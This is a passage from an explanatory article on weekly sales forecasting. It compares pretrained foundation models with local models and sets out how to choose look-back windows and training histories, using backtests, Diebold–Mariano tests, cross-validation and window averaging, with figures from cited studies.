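Most transformers of this kind also read their input in patches. The patch size had little effect on the weekly error, which was 0.779 with patches of 8 steps, 0.773 with 16 and 0.798 with 32. Patches could have been a problem for short weekly series, because a year is just over three of the 16-step patches that Wen and colleagues normally use.

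### Can pretraining replace history?

Foundation models are appealing because they might forecast a product with little history by using what they learned from other series. When Wen and colleagues trained their model only on artificial series, its error on real data was 17 per cent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. The error was 21 per cent below with only real series and 29 per cent below with a mixture of both. The model had evidently learned to recognise trends and cycles in general from the artificial series, which would be useful for a product unlike any in its training data.

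The Texas study shows how the benefit of pretraining changes as local data accumulate. Za'ter and Hodge trained the models on different shares of one year of local data. The table gives the average errors of day-ahead solar forecasts as a percentage of peak output.

| Model | No local training | 20% of the year | 60% | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, pretrained | 9.25 | 8.36 | 7.73 | 3.71 |
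| Chronos-Bolt, pretrained | 11.21 | 7.79 | 6.12 | 3.78 |
| PatchTST, from scratch | – | 16.25 | 8.12 | 4.18 |
| TimeXer, from scratch | – | 14.15 | 9.11 | 3.85 |
| LSTM, from scratch | – | 27.13 | 15.23 | 6.71 |

With a fifth of the year's data, the pretrained models had about half the error of the best models trained from scratch. With the full year, TimeXer, a transformer trained only on the Texas data, was nearly as accurate as the pretrained models. The earlier table shows the same pattern for global and local models. What a model learns from other series can make up for some missing local history, but it matters less as the local history grows.

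The pretrained models did badly without local training, and Za'ter and Hodge conclude that they need it before they are ready for use on a power grid. But the inputs in this study covered at most two days, so they contained no more than two daily cycles. A longer input might have made up for some of the missing training. Two years of weekly sales similarly give a foundation model only two yearly cycles, and the shop can't provide a longer input.

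Pretraining also helped at new sites. Za'ter and Hodge left about 45 per cent of the wind and solar sites out of training, then tested the models on them. TimesFM's solar error rose from 3.71 per cent at the sites it had trained on to 4.73 per cent at the new ones. PatchTST's rose from 4.18 to 6.76 per cent, and that of the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, from 6.71 to 12.35 per cent. The equivalent for a shop is a new product with enough sales to fill the model's input but not enough to train on.

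Brini's results suggest that a simple local model can forecast well without the pretraining that a neural network needs. Neural networks trained on 1,000 days of a single asset had losses 5 to 22 per cent higher than those of Log-HAR, a four-coefficient linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. Tiny Time Mixers, a pretrained model with no training on the assets, had losses only 1 to 2 per cent lower than Log-HAR's. Six of the nine foundation models did not beat Log-HAR at any lead time.

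Pretraining might compare more favourably on weekly data, because 1,000 weekly observations take 19 years to collect. Estimating four coefficients adds about 0.4 per cent to the squared error with 1,000 observations, but 2.6 per cent with the shop's 156, though this is only a rough guide because Brini's loss is not squared error. The shop could also average the two kinds of forecast. In Brini's tests, an equal-weight average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR was about as accurate as the better of the two, because they made different errors.

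Training on other series can make forecasts less accurate for an unusual product. In the varied collection, φ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose one product has a φ of −0.2 because its customers stock up. The global model's estimate of φ starts near 0.6 and moves towards −0.2 only gradually as sales data accumulate. With eight weeks of sales, the global model's extra error is about 41 per cent of the shock variance, compared with 14 per cent for a local model. With three years of sales, the figures are 1.7 and 0.6 per cent. A model trained on more varied series would adapt to this product sooner, but it would be less accurate on ordinary products with short histories.

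Adding more products also does not provide more Christmases to learn from. Suppose weather and the economy raise or lower the extra Christmas-week sales of all products together from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and chance affects each product separately, with a standard deviation of 20. From three Christmases, the shop can estimate one product's usual Christmas effect to within about 13 units. If all 1,000 products have the same usual effect, averaging them reduces the typical error to about 6 units. Adding even more products would barely reduce it further, because the same three years of weather and economic conditions affected them all.

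If the usual effect varies between products with a standard deviation of 30 units, the average across all products poorly predicts the effect for any one of them. Even the best combination of that average and the product's own record has a typical error of about 12 units, only slightly better than the 13 from the product's record alone. The training data of a foundation model trained on retail sales from other decades would include more Christmases, but from other shops and perhaps other countries.

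## Choosing the window lengths for a weekly forecast

Theory shows whether the best window gets longer or shorter when the noise, the lead time or the amount of data changes, but a shop has to run a test to find the best length in weeks. Suppose the shop now has 260 weeks (five years) of sales and still wants to forecast 13 weeks ahead.

### A procedure for 260 weeks

The shop should first write down which lead times affect its decisions, such as the first three if it reorders every week and deliveries take two weeks. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can easily favour whichever lead time suits a preferred model.

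The next step is to run the baselines, which are persistence, the seasonal naive forecast and the average of past sales. If a model can't beat the best baseline at a given lead time, the shop should use that baseline for that lead time.

A few well-spaced candidates are enough, such as 4, 13, 26 and 52 weeks for the look-back window (L) and 52, 104, 156 or all available weeks for the training history (T). The shop has to choose the two together, because a longer look-back window needs more training data. The table gives the number of training pairs for each combination.

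| Look-back window | T = 52 | T = 104 | T = 156 | T = 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 88 | 140 | 244 |
| 13 | 27 | 79 | 131 | 235 |
| 26 | 14 | 66 | 118 | 222 |
| 52 | none | 40 | 92 | 196 |

For a least-squares model with one coefficient per input week, three of the 16 combinations have fewer pairs than coefficients, so the shop can drop them without testing them. It should also drop T = 52 if the model has to learn a yearly cycle.

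In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that chooses the type of model and the training history together, using the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its R², which measures skill against a forecast of zero, was 0.049. This was 14 per cent higher than with the best fixed window, but the squared error was only about 0.6 per cent lower.

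The shop then divides its record into three parts. Weeks 1 to 156 are for training only, weeks 157 to 208 are for choosing the windows, and weeks 209 to 260 are for a final test. Each of the last two parts is long enough for 40 forecast origins. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends moving the origin one step at a time and making each test period as long as the real forecast horizon.

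At every origin in the choosing year, the shop fits the 13 remaining combinations and records the error at each of the 13 leads. This takes 520 fits, which is quick for a linear model but may be slow for a neural network. Only the winner and the baselines go on to the final test, which estimates how accurate the chosen model will be. For real use, the shop refits the winner on data up to week 260.

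This design provides almost no evidence on whether five years of training data are better than three, because "all available weeks" means only 156 weeks at the first origin of the choosing year and 195 at the last.

### Why one average is not enough

The earlier example with slow and fast components, in which the forecast is a scaled average of recent weeks, shows why the shop needs the error at each lead. If sales have a variance of 400, the expected squared errors are:

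| Weeks averaged | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | Average of all 13 leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 192 | 281 | 311 | 329 | 292 |
| 13 | 236 | 279 | 302 | 321 | 292 |
| 26 | 261 | 290 | 309 | 326 | 301 |
| 52 | 297 | 315 | 329 | 342 | 324 |

The 4-week and 13-week windows have the same average error, but they differ by lead time. One week ahead, the 13-week window's error is 23 per cent higher than the 4-week window's. The 4-week window is more accurate up to three weeks ahead, and the 13-week window is more accurate from four to 13 weeks ahead, so the shop could use each for the weeks it forecasts better.

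### Traps in the comparison

Some software tests each model from the earliest origin at which it has enough data. A model with T = 52 is then tested on two more years of data than one with T = 156, and those years may have been unusually easy or hard to forecast. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the mean squared error over 52 weeks typically differs from its true value by 20 per cent. The same model's scores in two separate years would typically differ by 28 per cent, while the scores of two reasonable windows often differ by a few per cent.

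Hirano and Wright (2018) explain in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* why look-back windows should be compared on the same test weeks. The unpredictable shocks in those weeks add the same amount to every window's score, so they cancel in the comparison. If the test weeks vary with the window, the shocks don't cancel, and in large samples they outweigh the effect of the window length.

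Another mistake is to choose the window on the final test data, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose 13 candidate windows are equally good, but their scores vary independently by about 3 per cent by chance. The best of the 13 will then look about 5 per cent better than it is. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) reports the best result from seven look-back windows for each model and data set. If those windows were chosen by test score, the published errors are too low for every model, although the comparison between models may still be reasonably fair.

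Hewamalage and colleagues also warn against smoothing or decomposing a series before splitting it into training and test sets. The shop therefore has to estimate its yearly pattern again at each forecast origin. Otherwise, every candidate will use data from the test year's Christmas.

### Four blocks in a year

One year of testing contains 40 overlapping 13-week forecasts but only four separate 13-week blocks. Suppose a 13-week look-back window has 12, 3 and 11 per cent less error than a 26-week window in the first, second and fourth blocks, but 6 per cent more in the third. The average reduction in error is 5 per cent, and the standard deviation between blocks is 8.4 percentage points.

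With four blocks, the standard error is 4.2, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −8 to 18 per cent. A difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Treating the 40 forecasts as independent, with the same standard deviation, would reduce the standard error to 1.3 and make that probability appear to be less than one in a thousand. The shop would need 14 blocks, or three and a half years of testing, for a 5 per cent advantage to be statistically significant at this level of noise.

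The usual formal test is the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference between two models' squared errors at each origin and divides the average difference, d, by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = d ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ₍h₋₁₎) / n].

Here n is the number of forecasts and γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes, the errors of ideal forecasts h steps ahead are unrelated once their origins are h steps apart. In small samples, forecasters multiply the result by a correction factor:

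√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n].

With 40 origins, the correction factor is 0.99 at one week ahead but 0.69 at 13 weeks. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) compares the corrected statistic with a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which would give the shop a threshold of 2.02. At 13 weeks, the uncorrected statistic has to exceed 2.02 / 0.69, or about 2.9. Even with the correction, the shop still has to estimate 12 covariances from 40 numbers. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) calls its own samples of 204 to 208 forecasts modest.

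Comparisons with the persistence forecast need extra care because its errors can be strongly correlated from week to week. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that such correlation can make the test seriously misleading, so that it finds differences that don't exist or misses real ones. The shop should plot the error differences over time. If one model leads for months and then the other does, the test's result means little.

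Running the test separately at 13 leads also makes it more likely that at least one will produce a winner by chance. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) mentions tests that evaluate several horizons together.

### Averaging over training histories

The shop will rarely know which training history is best, so it could fit the same model to several and average the forecasts. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick worked out how this averaging affects the forecasts when the mean of a series changes suddenly.

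Averaging forecasts from training histories of different lengths gradually reduces the influence of older data, because recent weeks appear in every history and the oldest weeks appear only in the longest. If the shop's model forecasts the mean of its training data, averaging the forecasts from histories of 52, 104, 156 and 260 weeks gives the latest year 51 per cent of the weight, the second most recent year 26 per cent and the third 13 per cent. The two oldest years share the remaining 10 per cent.

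Pesaran and Pick proved that, after one break in the level, the average of forecasts from windows of different lengths is less biased than the forecast from the longest window. The average may have a higher variance, but this adds little error. With 100 observations, no break and windows of 10 to 100, averaging raised the expected squared error by 0.7 per cent of the noise variance. When the level had shifted by one standard deviation 20 observations earlier, averaging lowered the expected squared error from 1.65 to 1.30 times the noise variance.

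*Exponential down-weighting* fits one model to all the data, multiplying an observation's weight by a constant γ for each week of its age, as in exponential smoothing. It takes slightly less computation than averaging but depends heavily on γ. With 260 weeks of data, γ = 0.95 gives the latest year 93 per cent of the weight, and γ = 0.99 gives it 44 per cent. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, 0.95 did better than averaging after large breaks and worse after small ones, and 0.99 did the reverse. A shop that doesn't know the size of the break has no obvious way to choose γ, which is an argument for averaging.

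They also tested the methods on weekly data, forecasting returns on 20 stock-index futures one week ahead. Averaging over ten windows of up to 156 weeks had the lowest root mean squared error of the nine methods, but the error was only 0.4 per cent lower than with a single 156-week window and 0.2 per cent lower than with all the data. Neither difference was statistically significant for any of the 20 indices. Weekly returns are close to unpredictable, so this is a weak test of whether averaging could improve sales forecasts. Averaging was significantly more accurate than one common alternative, using only the data after the last detected break, for 40 per cent of the indices.

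The shop would have to fit three or four models instead of one to average their forecasts. This is worth doing if the shop suspects its market has changed but doesn't know when.

### Cross-validated windows

*Cross-validation* automates the choice of training history. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, set aside the most recent part of the data, forecast it using every possible starting date for the training history, and kept the date with the lowest squared error. They also tried averaging the forecasts from all starting dates, either equally or with more weight on dates that had produced lower errors.

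Each simulated series had 100 observations, and each value depended on the previous value and on one other predictor. The figures are changes in squared error compared with using all the data, when the break comes halfway through the series.

| Effect of the other predictor | Cross-validated window | Weighted average | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +3% | +1% | +3% |
| Rises by half | −17% | −16% | −18% |
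| Doubles | −51% | −33% | −45% |

The choice between selecting a single window and averaging over several matters most after a large break, when a single window works better because it can exclude all the data from before the break. An evaluation period that is too long favours windows that worked well in the past, while one that is too short leaves the ranking to chance. Pesaran and Timmermann used the last 25 per cent of the data for evaluation.

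Hirano and Wright studied how much luck affects the choice, using breaks too small for any test to find reliably. The starting dates that cross-validation chose were widely scattered, often at one extreme or the other. They propose a variant called *Laplace cross-validation*, which takes a weighted average of all the starting dates instead of the single best one. The weight of each date is

exp(−½ × sum of squared errors ÷ error variance).

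Suppose training histories of 52, 104, 156 and 208 weeks have sums of squared errors of 54, 52, 51.5 and 52.5 times the error variance. Ordinary cross-validation picks 156 weeks, although the scores hardly differ. The Laplace version gives 156 weeks the most weight but averages the four lengths to about 141 weeks. If the scores came from overlapping 13-week forecasts, the formula would count the same shocks many times and make the weights too extreme, so one-week-ahead errors are safer here.

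The next table gives some of their simulation results for 100 independent observations around a changing level. Each figure is the extra squared error from not knowing the current level, as a percentage of the noise variance. The all-data column follows from their formulas.

| Change in level | All data | Cross-validation | Laplace version | Data after last detected break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
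| One break, halfway | 26 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| One break, three quarters through | 57 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Large random drift | 34 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 15.6 |

Ordinary cross-validation quadruples the estimation error when nothing has changed, but the increase is only 3.4 per cent of the noise variance. When the level has shifted by a full standard deviation, as in the middle rows, cross-validation reduces the error by far more than that. The Laplace version is steadier but responds too weakly to a recent break. Hirano and Wright evaluated each window on only the last 10 per cent of the sample, or ten observations, so part of the noise comes from that choice.

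Cross-validation is worth doing if the history probably contains a large change and the shop doesn't know when it happened. If the shop knows that a competitor opened in week 140, it can compare the full history with the weeks since then instead of searching through a hundred starting dates.

### A rule for gradual change

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, deal with relationships that drift smoothly. Under their assumptions, the best training history grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the full length of the record. Doubling the record therefore lengthens the best history by 59 per cent. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so they estimate the best length in steps:

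1. Test whether the model's coefficients have changed. If the test finds no change, use all the data.
2. If it does, fit a pilot model in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time, and read off the coefficients' values at the forecast origin. Cross-validation sets the length of data for this fit.
3. Make a forecast from those current values.
4. Fit the ordinary model to training histories of different lengths, and choose the length whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

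For a 260-week series, the narrowest suggested range runs from 61 to 163 weeks. Unlike several of the earlier methods, the rule works for forecasts several weeks ahead. Its weakness is that the last step selects the training history that most closely reproduces the pilot forecast, a single number, even when that forecast is bad.

Inoue and colleagues tested the rule on quarterly US data from 1984 to 2014 and compared it with a fixed history of 40 quarters. The rule often reduced the error in forecasts of economic growth one quarter ahead, by 1.3 to 7.7 per cent, but it hardly helped with inflation at short horizons. They found unstable coefficients in the growth models and stable ones in the inflation models, which probably explains the difference. The rule also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which they attributed to an outlier.

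One training history has to serve every coefficient, even if some drift faster than others. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the rule to models whose inputs are common movements estimated from many series, and this estimation adds another source of error. For a shop, the original rule makes sense mainly for a small regression, such as sales on price, when the shop has reason to think that customers' response is changing slowly.

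### Neural networks that choose their own look-back window

All these methods choose the training history. *Efficiently Enhancing Long-term Series Forecasting via Adaptive Lookback with Wavelets* (Tong and Yuan, 2026) instead adapts the look-back window separately for each forecast.

Their add-on takes a 512-step input and splits it into slow and fast components. For each component, a small network scores how useful every past step is, with negative scores allowed. The add-on sums the scores backwards from the latest step. The total rises while older steps seem useful and falls once they don't, so its peak suggests where to stop. The add-on fades values older than that point towards zero instead of cutting them off abruptly, which lets the network learn the cutoff during training. It then compresses the result into 256 values for an ordinary forecasting model.

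Across eight data sets and four models, the add-on lowered the squared error by an average of 3.2 per cent. The comparison is fairly demanding because the original models used the best of four fixed windows. For one model, CycleNet, Tong and Yuan also removed only the adaptive cutoff. The error rose by about 2 per cent on each of three data sets, which eliminated the whole gain on two and roughly half of it on the third. They used a single random seed, so effects of this size are uncertain.

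The add-on made each training step about 10 milliseconds slower, which often tripled the training time, but it removes the need to search over fixed window lengths. Errors on the hourly data still rose as the input grew to 4,320 steps, though much less than without the add-on.

None of the eight data sets is weekly, and 512 weeks is almost ten years, twice the length of the shop's record. Learning a cutoff for every forecast also takes far more training examples than one product provides. The add-on might suit a global model trained on thousands of long weekly series, but it is unlikely to help with 260 weeks of data on one product.

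### When a default does as well

The best evidence for a simple default comes from Hirano and Wright's test on 210 quarterly US economic series. They forecast each series one quarter ahead with a first-order autoregression and compared eight ways of choosing the training history against using all the data. On average, ordinary cross-validation raised the root mean squared error by 1.7 per cent and the rule of Inoue and colleagues by 0.3 per cent, while the Laplace version lowered it by 0.5 per cent. For the median series, no method beat using all the data.

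A sensible default is therefore to train on all 260 weeks of the shop's history, except any period the shop knows to be unrepresentative. For a linear model with a separate coefficient for each week in the look-back window, a window of 4 to 13 weeks plus calendar inputs is a reasonable start. The shop should change these settings only if an alternative is clearly better at the lead times it cares about.

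*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects the longest training window whose fit to recent data is not significantly worse than that of any shorter window. It judges significance by resampling the recent data many times and measuring how much the fit varies by chance. In tests on financial losses, the algorithm reacted to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic sooner than fixed windows did. Those tests used daily data, however, and a weekly series has only a fifth as many observations over the same period from which to detect a change.

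A shop with 1,000 products can get a clearer answer by choosing one pair of windows for all of them. Suppose the 8.4 per cent standard deviation between blocks combines variation shared by all products, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and variation specific to each product, with a standard deviation of 7.8 per cent. Averaging over 1,000 products almost eliminates the product-specific variation. The standard error over four blocks then falls from 4.2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a 5 per cent advantage just significant. As with the Christmas estimates, adding more products would barely reduce the error.
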